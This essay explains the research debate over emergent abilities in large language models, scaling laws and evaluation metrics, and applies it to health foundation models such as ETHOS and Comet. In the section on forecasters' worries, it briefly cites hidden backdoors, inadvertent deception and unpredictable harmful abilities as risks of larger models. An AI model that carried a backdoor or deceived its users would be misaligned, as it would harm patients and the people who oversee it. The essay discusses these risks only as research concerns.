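# Emergent capabilities in large models and whether they would appear in healthcare foundation models

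## Scale, emergence and health foundation models

An emergent ability of an AI model is one that smaller models of the same kind lack and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from their results. The definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected examples of language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, scoring no better than chance on a task until they passed a certain size. Developers train a foundation model once on a very large body of data and then put it to many uses. Health foundation models learn from health or biomedical data, such as hospital records, X-rays or measurements of gene activity, and developers are now enlarging them in much the same way as language models. Would a large enough health foundation model gain abilities that smaller ones showed no sign of?

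If abilities appear without warning as models grow, a hospital that tests a small version of a model learns little about the benefits or harms of the large version. If abilities grow gradually, results on small models are a fair guide, and a developer can estimate beforehand whether a model ten times larger would be worth its cost. Researchers still disagree about this even for language models. Some think the jumps are real, some think they come from how testers score the answers, and some think chance in training plays a part.

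### Tokens, parameters, loss and scaling laws

A token is the unit that a model reads and predicts. In a language model, it is a word or part of a word. In a model of patient records, it is a coded event, such as a diagnosis, drug order or hospital discharge, or part of one. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary, which can be small in health models. Delphi-2M, a model of people's disease histories described in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025), uses only 1,258 tokens. Comet, a family of models trained on the records of 118 million patients and described in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025), uses 7,105.

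Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Comet's three versions have 62 million, 119 million and one billion of them.

During training, the model reads a sequence and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The model's loss is the average over a large body of data, and training changes the parameters step by step to reduce it. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) this takes, and it grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens the model trains on.

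"Scale" can therefore mean parameters, tokens or compute, and these do not always increase together. Wei and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla, a language model that has a quarter as many parameters as the older Gopher but took about as much compute to train.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts loss from scale. It usually takes the form of a power law. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, write it as

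L(N) = (N / c)^α

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative number. Suppose that c is 10 million and α is −0.1. A model with 10 million parameters then has a loss of 1.00, one with 100 million a loss of 0.79, and one with a billion a loss of 0.63. In terms of probability, the model's typical confidence in the right next token goes from 37% to 45% to 53%. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same proportion, about 21%. Someone who had trained only the two smaller models could have worked out the third result without training anything.

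The figures are only an illustration, but Wei and colleagues note that such curves hold for language models over more than seven orders of magnitude. Other scaling laws give the best model size for a fixed amount of compute. In the one that Waxler and colleagues fitted to patient records, with ten times the compute, the best model has a little over three times as many parameters and is trained on a little over three times as many tokens.

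An ability could appear suddenly even if the loss curve is smooth. Loss is an average over every token in the data, and a particular ability, such as adding large numbers or recognising a rare disease, may affect too few tokens to change that average much.

### What "emergent" means

Wei and colleagues took their idea of emergence from physics, by way of Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Emergence in this sense means that as a system grows, its behaviour at some point changes in kind. The idea predates Anderson; the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the Victorian philosopher George Henry Lewes. In AI models, emergence looks like a test score that stays at chance level as the models grow, then rises once they pass some threshold size.

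Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this picture combines two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. An ability emerges sharply if it goes from absent to present over a narrow range of model sizes, and unpredictably if nobody can tell from the smaller models at what size the change will come. The two properties tend to occur together, because flat scores give no sign of a coming jump, but either can occur alone. For example, three models, each ten times larger than the last, might answer yes-or-no questions about X-rays, where guessing scores 50%. Scores of 50%, 50% and 90% would show a sharp rise, but it would be predictable if a formula had given the third size as the turning point. Scores of 50%, 60% and 62% would show no jump, yet extending the early trend would have led to a wrong forecast of 70% for the third model. For patient safety, unpredictability matters more than sharpness,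 because a hospital can prepare for a jump that it knows is coming.

How sharply an ability seems to emerge also depends on which model sizes researchers have tested. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, observe that language models commonly come in sizes of 13 billion, 70 billion and more than 150 billion parameters. They expect that testing models between these sizes would show a smooth transition.

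Health writing often uses "emergent" more loosely, for any useful ability that nobody trained the model for. Stanford researchers include writing a coherent insurance appeal, which they call an emergent capability, among the hoped-for benefits of medical foundation models. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* warns of a model that developers validate for summarising medical literature but that offers diagnoses when a user types in a patient's case. *Pharmacometrics in the Age of Large Language Models* combines the loose and strict senses by defining emergent behaviours as those that nobody programmed or that smaller models did not show. The mixture goes back to Wei and colleagues, who add that many of their tasks are also unpredictable in the sense that the training data did not explicitly include them.

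The loose use of "emergence" is a problem because it involves no comparison between model sizes, so a single model of any size can satisfy it. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, for instance, reports that reading comprehension emerges from general training alone, while most predictions about hospital patients need further training on labelled examples. This is a useful finding about kinds of training, but it doesn't show what a larger model would do.

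The loose use is also hard to verify. Rogers and Luccioni note that it could mean either that the training data contained nothing relevant to the ability or only that the developers did not know of anything relevant in it. They see no evidence for the first claim and no method yet for obtaining any, because nobody can trace a model's output back to everything in its training text that might have contributed to it. ChatGPT's plausible chess moves are unremarkable given how many chess games are on the web, and the insurance appeal may well have a similar explanation.

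*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes emergent capability from a more demanding standard, emergent intelligence, which it defines as solving a broad range of problems through compressed internal descriptions of the world. A pocket calculator is highly capable but lacks emergent intelligence by this definition. The question about scale concerns capability, so it leaves open whether a health model would count as intelligent in this sense.

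### Kinds of health foundation model

Health foundation models have little in common beyond their field. Stanford researchers reviewed more than 80 of them and divided those for clinical use into two broad groups. Clinical language models learn from clinical notes or biomedical articles and produce text. They extract drug names from a doctor's note, summarise a consultation or answer a patient's question. Patient-record models learn from the sequence of events in electronic health records, mostly recorded as billing and diagnosis codes.

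Most of the patient-record models in that review produced a list of numbers summarising the patient, which a clinician could not read. A second, smaller model then used the list to predict outcomes such as readmission. The newer models that the *Clin-JEPA* overview describes include some that generate the continuation of a patient's record, some that estimate the time until an event, and general language models that developers retrain on records written out as text.

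Another group of models learns from images, signals or cells. *Biomedical Foundation Model* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys models of X-rays and tissue slides, DNA, gene activity in single cells, protein structure and drug molecules. The groups overlap. For example, MedGemma, described in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, handles both medical images and text.

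The evidence that applies to a model depends partly on where its training started. MedGemma's developers built it from Gemma 3, a general model, so it began with whatever abilities Gemma 3 had, including any that appeared abruptly as general models grew. Waxler and colleagues trained Comet from random numbers, using the design of a language model, Qwen2, but none of Qwen2's learned parameters. Findings about chatbots therefore apply to Comet only by analogy, and only evidence from patient-record models can show whether the analogy holds.

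### From a patient's record to a predicted risk

The clearest example of a patient-record model is ETHOS, from *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (2024). Renc, Jia and colleagues trained it on MIMIC-IV, a research database covering more than 200,000 patients of a Boston hospital.

Renc and colleagues first turned each patient's record into a sequence of tokens by putting the events in chronological order and converting each into one to seven tokens. A diagnosis code becomes up to three tokens, ordered from the broad class of disease to the specific details. A laboratory result or blood pressure becomes two tokens, one for the type of measurement and one for the decile of all recorded values it falls into. This loses some precision, because the model gets no information about where a value lies within its decile. Blood pressures of 110 and 130, for example, fall into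 neighbouring deciles.

A timeline needs tokens for the time between events, because a repeat visit after a day means something different from one after a year. ETHOS has 13 such tokens, the shortest for 5 to 15 minutes and the longest for six months. Events less than five minutes apart have no gap token between them, and a gap of 1.4 years becomes three six-month tokens. Part of a timeline might be the sequence "hospital admission, lactate test, ninth decile, 15 minutes to 1 hour, transfer to intensive care".

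Training is then the same exercise as for a language model. Given the tokens so far, ETHOS predicts the next one, and the loss measures how far off it was. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models*, who reused the ETHOS method, write the probability of a whole timeline as a product of such guesses:

p(x₁, …, x_N) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N−1)

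Each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it, and N is the number of tokens in a timeline. Zhang and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the original ETHOS procedure. It had joined all patients into one long sequence and cut it into pieces, so one patient's history was sometimes used to predict the next patient's events.

A model that predicts the next token can simulate a patient's future by doing so repeatedly. ETHOS uses this method to estimate the risk that a newly admitted patient will die in hospital. It starts with the patient's history up to the admission token, draws the next token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, adds that token to the history, and repeats until it draws a discharge or death token. Because the draws are random, each run can produce a different timeline. Renc and colleagues ran 20 simulations for each admission and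 used the share that ended in death as the risk, so 3 deaths in 20 runs would give a risk of 15%.

Questions with a time limit work the same way. For readmission within 30 days, the simulation starts at discharge and the program adds up the gap tokens until they pass 30 days, unless a new admission or a death comes first. Some simulations reach the token limit before the period ends, and Comet's formula excludes them unless the event has already occurred. If 3 of 20 simulated years contain a stroke and 2 others stop early without one, the estimated risk is 3 in 18, or about 17%.

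Counting simulations gives a coarse estimate of risk. With 20 runs, the estimate can only be 0%, 5%, 10% and so on. If the model's underlying probability is 15%, the estimate will typically be off by about 8 percentage points. The problem is worse for rare outcomes. If the underlying probability is 1%, about four in five patients would receive an estimated risk of exactly zero. More runs help but require proportionally more computing. Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation*, used at least 100.

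Delphi-2M can avoid the problem for its basic predictions. Shmatko and colleagues added a component that predicts the time until the next event, so the model directly gives a daily rate for each of more than 1,000 diseases. It can also generate simulated timelines when needed.

ETHOS predicts hospital death and readmission zero-shot, meaning that it is not trained on cases labelled for these outcomes or shown examples when asked for a prediction. These predictions would count as emergent abilities in the loose sense of the term. But the ability to make them is not very surprising, because ETHOS is trained to predict tokens that include admissions, discharges and deaths.

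### How to tell whether the predictions are good

A model might give a 15% risk of death to a patient who later dies in hospital and a 5% risk to one who goes home.

AUROC, the most common measure in this field, shows only whether a model ranks patients correctly by risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of pairs, each with one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, in which the patient with the outcome received the higher risk. Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With one such pair in the right order, the AUROC is 1, and it would still be 1 if the model had given the two patients risks of 1.5% and 0.5%. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about a model for ovarian tumours. Dividing all its risks by 100 would not change the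 AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then appear not to need advanced surgery.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 15 in 100 patients given a 15% risk will have the outcome. To check this, researchers sort a large number of patients into groups with similar predictions and compare each group's average prediction with the share who had the outcome. The average gap is the expected calibration error. A model can have good calibration without good ranking, or the reverse. For example, a model that gave every patient the hospital's average death rate would be right on average, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it wouldn't rank any patient above another.

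The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. For the two patients it is (0.85² + 0.05²) / 2, or 0.36. With risks of 1.5% and 0.5% it rises to 0.49. A model that gave both patients 50% would score 0.25, better than either, because one of the two died.

Brier scores, where lower is better, can look good for a rare outcome even when a model predicts the same risk for everyone. Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues report scores between 0.01 and 0.14, depending on the task, and call them good to excellent. In their data 1.85% of patients died in hospital, and predicting 1.85% for everyone would score 0.018 on that outcome. For a combined outcome that affected 20% of patients, predicting 20% for everyone would score 0.16.

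If a hospital raises an alarm for every patient whose predicted risk is above some cutoff, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome who trigger an alarm. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall across all possible cutoffs. Many researchers prefer it to AUROC for rare outcomes, and Waxler and colleagues use it to assess predictions of new disease.

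The case for preferring PR-AUC when outcomes are rare is weaker than its popularity suggests. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that correcting the order of two adjacent patients in a ranking raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are, but raises PR-AUC more when they are near the top. The choice should therefore depend on how a hospital will use the ranking, however rare the outcome. PR-AUC suits a clinic that can call in only the ten patients at highest risk. It suits a screening programme badly if the serious error is missing someone the model ranked low. McDermott and colleagues also show that PR-AUC can favour improvements for groups in which the outcome is common over those in which it is rare. Van Calster and colleagues also object that precision and recall take no direct account of true negatives, the patients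 a model correctly does not flag.

A useless model's PR-AUC equals the share of patients who have the outcome, not 0.5. In the ETHOS test data, 2% of patients died in hospital and 7% of intensive-care patients died there, so a useless model would score about 0.02 and 0.07 on these outcomes. PR-AUC figures from different groups of patients are therefore hard to compare, but this problem does not arise when models of different sizes are tested on the same patients.

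## The case that large models gain abilities abruptly

Philip Anderson held that nobody can understand a large collection of particles by extrapolating from a few of them, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Chemistry therefore needs laws beyond those of physics, and biology needs laws beyond those of chemistry. In 2022 Wei and colleagues applied this idea to language models, with parameters and training compute in place of particles. Their main sign of emergence was a sudden rise in performance as models grew, which they called a phase transition, the physicist's term for a change of state such as water freezing. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that such a rise is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense.

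Most of the evidence for abrupt gains comes from few-shot prompting. A tester writes a few solved examples, adds a new question, and lets the model continue the text. The model's parameters don't change, so its ability to answer comes from its general training. One survey counts 137 abilities that have been catalogued as emergent.

### The evidence of 2022

The best-known case is addition. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes testing the models on 2,000 sums of two numbers below 1,000, counting only exactly correct answers. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of these sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion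 version got 80%. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at the 13-billion version, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train.

The largest version had not simply memorised the sums, as OpenAI's researchers found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems in the training data. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that the model was calculating. It is less certain that the ability appeared abruptly. Nearly all of the rise in accuracy lies between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained no version in between, so accuracy could have climbed quite smoothly across that gap.

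MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, history and several branches of medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored exactly 25% at both 2.7 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, according to *NRGPT* (2025). Ganguli and colleagues report that every version of Google DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Wei and colleagues place the threshold at 175 billion parameters for GPT-3, 280 billion for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla. They found the result striking because it might mean that no model below roughly that size could answer questions across so many subjects without looking things up.

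A model's score can stay near chance as it grows and then improve at a larger scale, as happened on the Word in Context test. The model reads two sentences that share a word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. "Discharge", for example, has different meanings in a sentence about sending a patient home and one about an infected wound. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 solved examples in its input, where guessing gives 50%, and rephrasing the task did not help. Its developers suspected that reading text in only one direction might make it harder for GPT-3 to compare two passages, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Chinchilla also failed the test. But Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction, rose clearly above chance when it grew from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. The largest version took about eight times as much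 compute to train as GPT-3.

Wei and colleagues concluded that greater scale had achieved what had seemed to require a new design. The result does not establish PaLM's 540 billion parameters as the threshold, though. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, scored 51.25% with one solved example and 58.46% with several. With one example, the condition in which Wei and colleagues compared the other models, it was still close to guessing.

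A method of using a model is also called emergent if it does nothing or does harm in small models but helps in large ones. The leading example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester gives the model solved examples that include the intermediate steps, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and other Google researchers found that this improved results only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" steps and did worse than when they answered directly. The researchers also read 50 solutions to school mathematics problems in which a 137-billion-parameter model had reached the correct answer, and the reasoning was correct in 48 of them.

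To see which kinds of ability appear abruptly, two of the paper's co-authors sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, by whether scores rose smoothly, jumped, or stayed flat. They expected reasoning tasks to jump most often but found no clear pattern. Tasks involving analogies, truthfulness and emotional understanding were among the most likely to jump, while arithmetic tasks, where much of the interest had started, were relatively unlikely to.

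### What Wei and colleagues conceded

Wei and colleagues did not claim that any ability requires a particular size. Their list has three-digit arithmetic appearing at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggest that better training data, including more code and more languages, may explain this, or design details such as splitting numbers into separate digits. Nobody had tested these differences one by one, because that would have cost too much.

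Training methods also changed the size at which abilities appeared. Teaching models to follow instructions at first helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but a different design soon extended the benefit to models with 11 billion. Training models to write out each step of a sum improved eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters. Without that training, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got only about one in ten five-digit sums right. Wei and colleagues also acknowledged that some abilities might never appear, and that others might appear but stop improving before they became useful.

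The most important concession in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is that small models were improving before their scores did. On six BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA's scores stayed near chance up to 27 billion parameters, but its loss on the same questions fell throughout that range. Critics who attribute the jumps to the choice of measure start from this observation.

Loss was harder to interpret on the three multiple-choice tasks. As the models grew, it fell for wrong answers as well as right ones, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. For example, a small model that gives 99% to one answer of each yes-or-no question and is right half the time has an average loss of 2.3. A larger model that gives 60% to one answer and is also right half the time has an average loss of 0.71. The loss has dropped by about two-thirds, but neither model does better than chance. In LaMDA,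 the probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged only at a certain size, and accuracy rose at the same point. This is a good argument that falling loss need not mean growing ability, but it rests on only three tasks, one of which had just 32 questions.

Wei and colleagues gave a more general reply to the claim that strict marking creates the jumps. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a long answer that is nearly right, so it can hide steady progress. But scores also jumped on MMLU, Word in Context and the other classification tasks in their collection, where the model only has to choose an option. On three tasks with written answers, scores that give partial credit jumped just as exact match did. These results rule out long answers as the only explanation. They are less conclusive about marking in general, because multiple-choice marking is also all or nothing, with no credit until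 the model ranks the right option first.

### The same abilities in much smaller models

Wei and colleagues allowed that smaller models might later gain the same abilities, and this happened quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025 State of AI in 10 Charts* (2025), the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU in 2022 was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction. Starting from PaLM makes the reduction look larger, because Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, was already well above chance in 2022. Measured from Chinchilla, the reduction is about 18-fold. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives Phi-3-mini's score as 69% and credits the advance entirely to the training data, a mixture of heavily filtered web pages and text written by other models.

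*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimates the rate of this trend. It defines a model's "capability density" as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match the model's scores, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A 2-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The highest density among openly available models doubled about every 3.3 months, although the paper notes that this rate depends on the tests and reference model used.

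Parameter counts exaggerate the change, because developers now train small models on far more text. Wei and colleagues' compute figures for GPT-3 follow a rule of six operations per parameter per training token. The estimates in the last five rows apply the same rule to Phi-3-mini and to four small models compared in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | MMLU score |
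|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, second-largest version but one | 6.7 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 25% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 60% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | 69% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 39.8% |
| Gamayun | 1.47 billion | 2.6 trillion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 46.4% |
| EuroLM | 1.66 billion | 4 trillion | 4.0 × 10^22 | 28.3% |
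| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | 60.2% |

Qwen3 matches Gopher with about 165 times fewer parameters but two-thirds of the compute, so most of the reduction in parameters comes from training longer. Better data and methods account for the rest. Gemma 3 used about as much compute as the GPT-3 version in the first row and scores 15 points higher. EuroLM is larger than Gemma 3 and used more than three times the compute, but it barely beats guessing.

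Some of the gain may come from training that suits the test. MMLU's questions have been public for years. Gamayun's developers suspect that Qwen3's training text leaned towards similar material, because its lead over their model shrinks from 13.8 points on MMLU to 0.42 points on the average of all their tests. The model size needed to solve the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, which Google's researchers used for chain-of-thought prompting, has fallen in the same way. Qwen3 solves 68.7% of them with 1.7 billion parameters, and Gamayun solves 56.4%. The range of scores among models of similar size has not narrowed either. *IronLLM* reported in September 2026 that its 0.6-billion-parameter model beat a model over 50% larger by 21 points on GSM8K. In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) found that a newer 8-billion-parameter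 model beat an older 13-billion-parameter one at combining clues scattered across documents, though they tested each model on only 15 problems.

The model size needed for addition has fallen furthest. Papailiopoulos, an AI researcher, asked two AI coding assistants for the smallest model of GPT-3's general type that could add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. They produced models of 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Other people then tried to build smaller ones, and the smallest trained model on the leaderboard has 62 parameters and got every test sum right. Several entrants had noticed that accuracy dropped sharply at around 800 parameters, but later entrants got past this by changing the design and the training. These models can only add, whereas GPT-3 picked up addition as a by-product of learning to predict text. But they show that GPT-3's threshold had little to do with how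 many parameters addition needs.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, distinguishes procedures, such as reasoning or following instructions, from facts that nobody can work out, such as the year a particular museum opened. Better training can fit a procedure into fewer parameters, but a fact takes up a certain number of bits however good the training. Earlier studies put a model's capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity and tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. If facts had become as compressible as procedures, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable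 from zero.

Li discarded any question that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, which somewhat favours this result by building in some dependence on size. However, leaving each reference model out in turn barely changed the fit. The filter also matters less for the finding about time, which compares models of equal size.

There is no fixed threshold in model size for skills such as arithmetic or for a broad exam such as MMLU, but there is something close to one for recall of obscure facts. In Li's account, each grade of obscurity has its own S-shaped curve, with its own typical size at which models begin to answer correctly, and the average over all seven grades is nearly straight. A medical chatbot needs both procedural skills and obscure facts. A small model may learn to adjust a dose to a patient's weight, which is a procedure, but it will probably have to look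 up the signs of a disease that affects one person in a million.

### Why forecasters worried

A few months before Wei and colleagues published, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic warned that a harmful ability could appear in a large model after being absent from every smaller model anyone had tested. The abilities that had appeared this way by then, such as addition, were harmless. A company can use scaling laws to predict how far its next model's loss will fall, which makes the cost of training easier to justify, but not which specific things the model will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. Companies therefore have good reason to build larger models quickly and little means of foreseeing the consequences.

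They also worry that an ability may go unnoticed in a model of any size until somebody happens to ask for it, because people can put any question to a language model. To illustrate this, they had language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using records of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. They think no machine-learning system should make such predictions, and nobody had built these models to do so. They chose the case because its problems are flagrant, and they expect unplanned abilities to turn up in the same way where the harm is harder to see.

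Wei and colleagues shared the concern and listed hidden backdoors, inadvertent deception and harmful writing as risks that might appear only in future models. They also noted that some risks grow gradually. For instance, larger models memorise more of their training data, which is serious if the data are patients' records.

Falling thresholds change the concern but do not remove it. A regulator who examines only models above a certain number of parameters will miss abilities that small models later gain from better data, and an ability that surprises people in a very large model may appear two years later in one that runs on a hospital's own computers. Even within a single series of models, trained in the same way on the same data, the problem of 2022 remains, because smaller models' scores may not predict a larger model's abilities. GPT-3's MMLU scores at 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters did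 not indicate how the 175-billion version would perform. Wei and colleagues and their critics disagree about whether a better measure would have done so, and other researchers suspect that a different random start to training could have changed the size at which the jump occurred. A developer of patient-record models cannot take a threshold such as 100 billion parameters from this literature.

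## The case that abrupt gains come from the choice of measure

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that models improve steadily at a task as they grow, and that the way testers score the task makes this progress look like a sudden jump. Asking too few questions to detect a weak ability and testing too few large models add to the effect. Their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

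### How steady progress can look like a jump

The argument begins with the scaling law L(N) = (N / c)^α. Because loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token, that probability is

p(N) = exp(−(N / c)^α)

and it rises smoothly towards 1 as the number of parameters N grows. Now suppose that an answer has k tokens and that the tester gives credit only if all of them are right. If the model's errors on different tokens are independent of each other, the chance of credit is

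exact match ≈ p(N)^k

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not independent. In a sum, for example, one carrying mistake can make several digits wrong. They use the formula as an approximation. For a ten-token answer, it gives these results.

| Probability that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
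| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Suppose that five models, each larger than the last, have the probabilities in the first column. Going from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 percentage points to the exact-match score, while the much smaller step from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 55. The third column approximates the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. Its average is about k(1 − p), so every rise of 0.1 in p removes one error. The same answers from the same models would therefore look like an emergent ability to a tester who plotted the second column and like steady improvement to one who plotted the third.

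Multiple-choice marking is also all or nothing, but it distorts progress differently. Suppose four models of increasing size give the right answer to a yes-or-no question probabilities of 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55. Their marks are 0, 0, 1 and 1, while their Brier scores improve gradually from 0.30 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20.

This explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole exam. An exam's average score rises suddenly only if many questions cross the halfway point at about the same model size. Li's questions about obscure facts crossed it at different sizes, and their average rose in almost a straight line. The formula doesn't explain why questions in 57 subjects on MMLU would cross together, so the wide gaps between the model sizes tested may account for more of that jump than the marking does.

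### Abilities too weak for the test to register

The lowest score above zero on a 100-question test is 1%, so the test cannot accurately measure a success rate below that. The first model in the table gets about one answer in a thousand completely right. On a 100-question test it has a 90% chance of getting none right, and the tester would probably conclude that it lacks the ability. Exact match makes this problem worse because it pushes weak models' scores towards zero, where only a very large test can distinguish them.

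*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) offers a remedy that takes less work than writing thousands of questions. The tester samples the model's answers to the same question until one or two are right, up to about 100,000 attempts, and estimates the success rate from the number of attempts. The method doesn't yet cover yes-or-no or multiple-choice tests, where random guessing is quite often right.

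### Rescoring GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation first on arithmetic, using the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, after seeing two solved examples. For answers four or five digits long, accuracy jumped at the largest size, but the token edit distance of the same answers improved steadily. When the researchers generated many more questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts.

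The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes this reading. It objects that the edit-distance curves are uneven for some answer lengths and that the claimed match with the formula has no error bounds or statistical tests. It also notes that the plots with extra questions use a logarithmic scale for accuracy, which can make a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. That complaint is fair, since such a rise is large on any scale. But the extra questions did show that the small models had some ability, which matters for predicting a rise. The gap in model sizes is again a harder problem to fix, since the largest model is 26 times the size of the next one.

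They next searched BIG-Bench for jumps automatically, using an "emergence score", which is roughly the total rise in performance divided by the typical step from one model size to the next. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred measures produced any case that passed the cutoff. They repeated the analysis with a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, had drawn up by hand. Those abilities appeared under only 4 of the 39 measures, and two measures, exact match and multiple-choice marking, accounted for over 92% of them. Finally, they rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

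According to the survey, the cutoff was an emergence score of 100, and a clear jump can fall below it. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% rise 85 points in total with a typical step of 10, so their emergence score is 8.5. Four models climbing in equal steps would get 3. To pass 100, the typical step must be less than a hundredth of the total rise, so the scores must be almost flat before they jump. The survey suggests also counting emergence scores between 20 and 100, but its own example is below 20. The objection is weaker than it seems, because Wei's list doesn't depend on the emergence score and leads to nearly the same result.

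Another weakness of the 92% figure is that if most BIG-Bench tasks used exact match or multiple-choice marking, most jumps would occur under those two measures even if the measures did not cause them. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways and that the other measures show no jumps. They checked this directly by rescoring LaMDA, but the survey counts only three tasks in that check, and one of them, matching Swahili proverbs to English ones, had no jump to remove.

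Chance could also produce some of the catalogued jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 90,000 combinations, though Schaeffer and colleagues put the number at about a million. Among that many curves, a few will look abrupt by accident.

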